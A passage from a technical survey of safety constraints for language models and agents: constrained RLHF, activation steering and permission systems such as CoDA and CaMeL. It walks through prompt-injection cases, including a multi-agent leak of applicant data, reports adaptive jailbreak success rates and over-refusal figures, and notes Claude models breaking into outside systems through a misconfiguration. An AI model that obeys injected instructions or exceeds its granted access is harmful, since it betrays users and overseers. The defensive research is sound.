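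In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would occur about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. However, every trained model passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In another experiment, with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

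The guarantee assumes that users send the kinds of prompts used in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed weight. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

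E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(0, E[c(x, y)] − d)

CS-RLHF uses the linear penalty on violations rather than the weighted sum that Dai and colleagues tested, so the evidence against weighted sums doesn't apply to it.

Pandit and colleagues make a weaker case against Lagrangian training. They object that a multiplier needs tuning for each prompt, but a limit on expected cost has only one multiplier for all prompts. They also object that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only on average over training, when jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) make a guarantee for each response essential. But they acknowledge that their own objective limits only the expected cost, not the cost of each response.

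The two approaches are also closely related. Boero and colleagues show that a linear penalty with weight λ amounts to a multiplier capped at λ. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) generalize this by training a policy against the worst objective in a bounded set. The set can contain different cost functions as well as different multipliers, which is one way to allow for errors in a learned cost model.

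Pandit and colleagues prove that, if rewards never exceed R_max in size and the penalty weight λ is at least R_max/ε, the best model under their formula exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof assumes that the best model within the limit has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be negative, λ has to be twice as large. For example, if rewards lie between −10 and 10, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 takes a weight of 2,000. In one experiment they used a weight of 30, which would guarantee only that the violation is at most 0.67 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. The exact-penalty theorem is more encouraging because the weight only has to exceed the multiplier at the solution, although that multiplier is unknown.

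That experiment compared a fixed weight of 30 with a multiplier that moved between 3 and 10. With the fixed weight, every response scored as safe, though many became much less helpful. With the moving multiplier, many responses to jailbreaks still scored as unsafe. Since the fixed weight was at least three times as large, the comparison can't separate the effect of keeping the weight constant from the effect of its size.

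CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without rankings. Pandit and colleagues argue that rankings can push a safe response's cost above zero, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. In their example, a safe response is ranked as more harmful than another safe response with a cost of −0.9, and its own cost comes out at about 0.1. But the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes the safety labels of both responses in every comparison. With one label per comparison, the cost in the example is −0.45, which correctly classifies the response as safe.

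Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the older cost model accepted only 94 as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. It tended to classify responses as unsafe if they contained words such as "dangerous", even when they were refusals. A cost model like this makes the constraint too tight and penalizes good answers.

Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, CS-RLHF won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. The difference was far larger on 120 new jailbreak prompts, where 106 of CS-RLHF's responses were rated safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. But CS-RLHF's own cost model rated those responses, and the language model had been trained to satisfy it. Pandit and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effect of the cost model from that of the penalty.

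### Making the last model the good one

The complaint that Lagrangian methods work only on average has a basis, because many proofs cover the average of all the models produced during training, whereas a company releases the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the difference with a problem whose simplest version is to minimize x · y over y while maximizing it over x. The solution is (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, plain updates circle this point, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step, or twelvefold over 500 steps.

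Their remedy is to predict the next gradient. If g is the latest gradient for the multiplier, the update uses

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ = gₜ + (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

This is the PI control update with equal coefficients, applied to ln λ. Li and colleagues prove that the full method, which also predicts the next policy, shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a constant factor per step. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. For a real network, they prove that the last model ends up close to the solution, and how close depends on the errors in each update. The theorem contradicts the claim by Pandit and colleagues that Lagrangian methods can't have a guarantee without averaging.

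In a test on Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models, the new update met the constraint, and the plain update did worse on both reward and safety. Li and colleagues deliberately chose large step sizes that make the plain update unstable, so the result shows that the new update works even with poor settings, but not that it is better than a well-tuned plain update. The test used the prediction only for the multiplier and trained the policy in the usual way.

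### Multipliers at inference

A multiplier can also act after training. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), leaves the language model unchanged. It generates several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

To find λ, they use the fact that the RLHF problem has a formula for its solution if the policy can be any distribution over responses:

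π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β)

The expected cost under this distribution never rises as λ grows, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the λ at which the cost equals the limit. If the limit changes, an engineer can repeat the search without retraining the language model.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give response A, with r = 2 and c = 1, or response B, with r = 1 and c = −1. With β = 1 and no multiplier, the formula gives A a probability of 73%, and the expected cost is 0.46. At λ = 0.5, each response has a probability of 50%, and the expected cost is 0.

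Picking the best of several responses only approximates this distribution. At λ = 0.49, A scores slightly higher than B, so the best of four responses is A unless all four are B. A's probability is therefore 94%, and the expected cost is 0.875. The effect is weaker over many different prompts. In the experiments, the calibrated λ kept the cost within the limit, while smaller values exceeded it and larger ones made the responses less helpful than necessary. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a heuristic for methods that apply the score token by token.

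On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with this selection method had the best balance of any method that left the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. LARA still limits expected cost, which can miss rare but severe failures.

Selection could instead enforce a limit on each response. Pandit and colleagues also choose among several candidates, but subtract λ · max(0, c − d) from each one's score, where c is the candidate's cost and d is the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response can exceed it only slightly. With ten candidates, over 90% of responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. An engineer could build in a constraint on the cost model's score by rejecting every candidate over the limit and refusing to answer if none remained.

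### Correcting the model's internal states

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) build a constraint into a language model's computation. Their method, BarrierSteer, is the closest in this group to an optimization layer. As the model processes each token, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. BarrierSteer reads the state hₜ at layer 20 and may change it before the later layers use it.

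Small networks first learn to classify these states. Each one gives a score bₖ(h), and a state counts as safe if no score is negative. Tran and colleagues label whole responses, so every state in a harmful response counts as unsafe, even at a harmless opening word. They combine the scores into one smooth function:

B(h) = −(1/κ) · ln Σ exp(−κ · bₖ(h))

B is never larger than the smallest score, so B ≥ 0 ensures that no score is negative.

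BarrierSteer then treats B as a control barrier function and the change from one state to the next as a velocity u. It solves

minimize ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖²
subject to ∇B(hₜ) · u ≥ −α · B(hₜ)

and replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. Using the formula for a single linear constraint, the correction took 2.4 milliseconds for each corrected token, compared with 34 for a general QP solver and at least 140 for SaP, an earlier method that uses gradient descent.

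Suppose the state is a single number and B(h) = h. If the state was 1 and the model moves to −3, the constraint with α = 0.01 requires u ≥ 0.03, so the new state is 1.03, which is safe. If the state was already −2, the same correction gives −1.97, which is still unsafe. At this setting, BarrierSteer is good at keeping a state in the safe region but slow to bring one back, whereas a projection would return it immediately.

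Tran and colleagues trained the classifiers on responses to nine kinds of attack and tested them on harmful requests that were not in the training data. They also used an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer:

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics problems solved |
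|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The known attacks almost always failed, but the adaptive attack still worked about half the time on Gemma. Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score fell by nearly half. The drop may not be specific to BarrierSteer, because the score fell just as far with three other steering methods and with a correction ten times weaker.

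A stronger correction stops more attacks but damages the model. When Tran and colleagues raised the correction strength α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

Classifiers for different kinds of harm also work together. In a separate test with 14 categories of harm, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses to 22.8% of prompts. Using one classifier at a time reduced this to 4.7% on average, and using all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

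Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected change satisfies the barrier condition. If B is already negative, the violation shrinks gradually. For the proof, they assume that the difference between successive states describes the state's local movement well, although a language model's state can jump from one token to the next.

The larger gap is between the model's state and its text. The formula for B is exact, but the classifiers inside it learned from examples what a harmful response looks like. If an attacker finds a prompt for which the model writes harmful text while B stays positive, the constraint holds and BarrierSteer makes no correction. Tran and colleagues therefore claim the guarantee only if the classifiers have captured the intended property, and they claim no worst-case guarantee for the text.

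## Built-in constraints for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. The model receives a request, plans steps and writes a tool call, which names a function and gives values for its arguments. Other software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next call. This continues until the model ends the task.

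Suppose a user asks a banking agent to refund whatever a certain account has sent. The agent has to look up recent transactions, find the payment and send the same amount back. An engineer can state several rules for this task formally:

- The agent may use only the lookup and payment tools.
- The amount must be a number.
- The recipient must be the account that the user named.
- The lookup must come before the payment.

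"Do no harm" can't be added to this list because the text of a payment call can be the same whether the payment is an honest refund or the last step of a fraud. As with harmless answers, the only substitute for a formal definition is a trained classifier's score.

### What a schema guarantees

Commercial providers already build in the simplest of these rules. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Strict tool use* describes a setting that guarantees that the arguments of Claude's tool calls match a JSON schema. The setting uses constrained decoding, so the model can't write a word where the schema requires a number. Anthropic offers the same kind of guarantee for whole answers, and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, documents a strict setting for tool names and arguments.

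Like any mask, these settings guarantee only the form of the output, so a call that refunds the wrong account can still match the schema. Anthropic's setting also supports only part of the JSON Schema language, so it may not support some rules that a schema can express.

Restricting an agent to a list of tools can even make unnecessary calls more likely. If the list has no entry for "none", the model can't decline to call a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee kept "None" on the list and found that small models often still declined less. The tests used 200 requests in two versions, one with a suitable tool among the ten on offer and one without. The models answered either in free text or under a mask that allowed only the ten names and "None". The table shows how the mask changed accuracy, in percentage points:

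| Model | Language of request | Declining when no tool fits | Choosing the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The mask therefore made the models better at choosing a tool and mostly worse at declining. But it also ended each answer after one line. A third set of runs, with the short answer but no list, separates the effect of the shorter answer from that of the list. For the smallest model in Korean, the shorter answer lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points and the list raised them by 19.5. For Qwen3-4B in English, the shorter answer accounts for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained in choosing tools. The model probably lost those 53.7 points in free text by discussing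 alternatives, because the scoring counts any answer that names two or more tools as wrong.

Switching from short answers to the list turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. Of those wrong answers, 545 had been unreadable. Lee concludes that the mask mainly repairs the output and does not improve the model's judgement. The results cover only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the largest model's performance at declining fell the least.

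Lee also describes a study with the opposite failure. Li, Zhang and Lv found that a JSON schema stopped every open model they tested from calling tools, because the schema never allowed the bracket that opens a call. In both cases, an engineer who wanted to control the form of an answer also changed which actions the model could take. Output constraints can also be misused, because whoever controls them controls which answers a model can give.

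### Permissions enforced during decoding

An agent also reads text that its user didn't write, such as web pages and emails. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text. The attacker might use a transaction's subject line to tell the banking agent to send money to another account.

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDA, a method that limits what a prompt injection can achieve without having to detect it. CoDA fixes a policy for each task before the agent reads any outside text. The policy lists the permitted tools and can restrict sensitive arguments, such as recipients, to permitted values. Other constraints apply to web addresses and to copying protected text into outgoing emails.

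CoDA works with diffusion language models and acts in every round of generation:

1. The model predicts every token.
2. CoDA takes the most likely version and finds the tool names and protected arguments in it.
3. It sets the probability of tokens that don't fit a permitted value to zero.
4. The model uses the corrected prediction in the next round.

CoDA checks whole values because checking each token separately could allow "Al-ob", a mix of the permitted recipients "Al-ice" and "B-ob". When CoDA corrects a tool name, it also makes the model regenerate arguments that belonged to the old tool.

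Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions. Their attacker could try up to 100 injections for each case and improve them after seeing how the agent behaved. They compared policies that people had reviewed with policies that three commercial models wrote from the user's request alone. With the model DiffusionGemma, the share of attacks that succeeded was:

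| Tasks | No policy | Reviewed policy | Model-written policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% |

The benchmark's own fixed injections succeeded at most 7.5% of the time against the unprotected agent, so testing with them alone would have made the agent look much safer than it was.

The reviewed policies went through several rounds of revision, and Cardei and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what CoDA can achieve. In the banking results, a guardrail that prompts a language model to recognize attacks let through 6.3% of them, fewer than CoDA did with any of the model-written policies. The difference is small, but it means that strictly enforcing a mediocre policy is not necessarily safer than using a good soft defence.

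Even a sensible policy can allow harm. For the refund task, Claude Opus 5 permitted only a transaction lookup and a payment, and restricted the recipient to the account the user named. Cardei and colleagues list recipients and new passwords as protected banking fields, but not amounts. An injection that inflated or repeated the refund would therefore not violate this policy. Cardei and colleagues accept that an attacker can still influence which permitted actions an agent takes, and they leave open-ended rules about meaning out of scope.

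### Permissions enforced outside the model

Software around the model can also enforce permissions, as a safety filter does for a robot. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a prominent example. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes the whole plan as a short Python program. The quarantined model extracts information from outside text but can't call tools.

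An interpreter then runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these labels and allows or blocks the call. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and send him a meeting time. A hidden instruction in the messages can't add a step, because the plan already exists. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the policy function is meant to block the call that would use it.

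In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that this protection can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

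The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which trusted the whole request as if it came from a user. The notification agent's plan then included an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Under a mild assumption about what agents can do, any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data can depart from its intended plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the untrusted data never reaches the receiving agent's planner. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that few of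 the benchmark's attacks exploited the weakness. These tests used no policy functions, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the sequence of calls.

A boundary outside the model also works only if it is set up correctly. In four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic believes the intended isolation would have prevented this.

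### Rules about the order of steps

CaMeL's policy functions judge one call at a time, but some rules concern the whole run. Temporal logic can express these rules by adding words such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example

G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)

where G means "always". The formula forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not been authenticated.

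CaMeLoT adds such rules to CaMeL and checks them before the plan runs. It translates the Python plan into a finite-state machine, with a state for each point in the program. Each state has labels for the tool called there, the tools already called, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. A program called a model checker then examines every path through the machine. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

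One of its rules for payments is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "always, on every path", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted text. The rule would stop an injection from inflating the refund. But if the engineer classifies transaction records as untrusted, the rule would also block a legitimate refund, because its amount has to come from those records.

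Checking an agent's plan before running it avoids wasted work. Suppose a security team's agent may isolate a computer from the network only with approval, but its plan has no approval step. CaMeL would detect this only when the agent tried to isolate the computer, perhaps after a long analysis, whereas CaMeLoT would reject the plan at the start. CaMeLoT's check covers any number of loop repetitions, so it can reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as the size of a payment, still need a check during the run.

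Another approach lets the agent choose one step at a time and rejects choices that would break a rule. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for Autogrammar, an agent that learns the grammar of a query language from examples. At each step, the model may propose a grammar, test one, change the training examples, generate new ones or return a final answer. If its choice breaks a temporal rule, the software rejects it and asks the model to choose again.

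One rule forbids the agent from testing the same grammar twice unless the examples have changed, and another requires it to return an answer once its time is up. Together, such rules made Autogrammar 3.8 times faster with no statistically significant loss of precision. Precision here appears to mean the share of a grammar's rejections that are correct. But for one of the three languages, recall fell from 56% to 18%, so the faster agent's grammars apparently accepted many more invalid programs.

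Autogrammar's strongest safety guarantee comes from the list of actions it can take. It can't train on the test data because none of those actions reads that data. Cheang and colleagues expect the approach to work for other agents but say this needs further study.

A rule that something must eventually happen is harder to enforce, because no single call breaks it. In CaMeLoT's example, an agent must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. *MENTOR* (2026), another system that checks each proposed call, blocks the agent from ending the task while required steps remain. This prevents the agent from stopping early, but it can't make a stuck agent complete the task.

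*Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that standard temporal logic gives yes-or-no answers, but a language-model agent's safety is a matter of probability. Enforcement removes much of this difficulty, since a blocked call never runs, however unpredictable the model is. The difficulty remains when a rule depends on a fact that a model has to judge. MENTOR uses a language model to label facts stated in ordinary language. If that model mislabels a message as an approval, the system may allow a forbidden call, just as a robot's filter allows too high a speed when its sensor is wrong.

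### Rules about what code will do

Agents often act by writing programs, and a program with correct syntax can still crash. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained decoding to some of the errors that occur when a C program runs. It checks for division by zero, variables used before they have a value, and null pointers, which are memory references that point nowhere.

If a program contains the expression 16 / num and num could be zero, nothing the model writes afterwards can make it safe. AGDecode therefore has to reject any token that would leave no safe way to complete the program. It represents the unwritten parts of the program as holes and turns the program and the safety rules into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether the holes can be filled in a way that satisfies the rules. In one test, the model began a function with a check that an array pointer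 wasn't null. When Maghera and colleagues deleted this check, AGDecode no longer allowed the model to read from the array.

With an ideal solver, one that always finds the answer, AGDecode is provably sound and complete, meaning it rejects every token that makes a safe program impossible and no others. A real solver may run out of time. AGDecode can then reject the token, which keeps the output safe but may block good code, or accept it and check again later.

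Maghera and colleagues used the second option, with a five-second limit per check, when they had the model CodeLlama-13B write solutions to 77 programming problems at three sampling temperatures. Between 22% and 25% of the checks reached the limit. The solver usually rejected a bad token within two milliseconds, but approving a good one took a median of 1.1 to 2.0 seconds. At the lowest temperature, 912 checks timed out, for a total of 76 minutes of waiting, or about a minute per problem.

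Accepting an unchecked token does no harm if the solver later approves the whole program up to that point. If the solver finds an error, AGDecode can't go back and replace the token responsible. Maghera and colleagues consider token-by-token checking mostly infeasible and suggest checking at the end of each statement, when fewer continuations are possible. Their rules leave out most of how memory works, so an approved program could still read past the end of an array.

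### How far built-in constraints scale

Engineers can now build in rules that go far beyond the format of a call, covering recipients, the source of an argument, the order of steps and some effects of running code. Writing the right rule for each task is harder. In the banking tests, CoDA prevented every attack under reviewed policies but not under policies that models wrote. Maghera and colleagues warn that writing comprehensive rules by hand is also complex and prone to error. Adding more of these formal rules would still not amount to "do no harm", because each covers only a kind of harm that its author foresaw.

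The computation needed depends on the kind of rule. Checking a name against a list takes little computation, but AGDecode's solver is still too slow to check every token. With reviewed policies, CoDA left the average time per Slack task almost unchanged at about 6 seconds but raised the average for Workspace tasks from 6 to 19 seconds. A commercial model took 5 to 9 seconds to write a policy, which cost roughly 1 to 4 cents. These amounts of time and money are small for most tasks.

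The effect on task success is mixed. While under attack, DiffusionGemma completed the following shares of its tasks:

| Tasks | No policy | Reviewed policy | Model-written policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 62.9% | 66.7% | 48.1–51.9% |
| Workspace | 50.0% | 51.7% | 45.8–54.2% |
| Travel | 25.2% | 68.8% | 60.0–65.7% |
| Banking | 54.2% | 44.4% | 50.7–54.9% |

CoDA helped most on the travel tasks, which attacks had often kept the unprotected agent from completing. On the banking tasks, the reviewed policies stopped every attack but also blocked some legitimate work. Under the benchmark's weaker fixed attacks, the reviewed policies lowered task success by 4 to 13 percentage points in three of the four areas.

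The timing of enforcement also matters. When Cardei and colleagues applied the reviewed policies only in the last round of generation, success under attack fell to 35.5% on Slack and to zero on banking. Enforcing the policies from the start lets the model adapt the rest of the call to each correction.

Constraints can also improve ordinary performance if a model's main problem is invalid calls. Maninger and colleagues found this for web services, with similar trends on synthetic tasks and code from real projects. CaMeL completes fewer tasks, a loss that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe as comparatively modest. Multi-CaMeL's loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the strongest, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

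Built-in constraints are weakest against harm that comes from a sequence of permitted steps. If the banking agent may send at most 100 per payment, it can still send 5,000 in 50 payments. A limit on the total prevents this, but the agent might then schedule future payments with a different tool. Engineers can add rules only for the patterns they think of.

A more general approach from robotics is to allow an action only if the system can stay safe afterwards. This requires a model of what each action leads to. Engineers can model a car's brakes well enough, but nobody has a comparable model of how people and other software will respond to an agent's emails and payments. Tests have also paid little attention to sequences of actions. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks whole records of tool calls against temporal rules, reports that existing evaluations either check only whether single calls are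 correct or rely on language models as judges.
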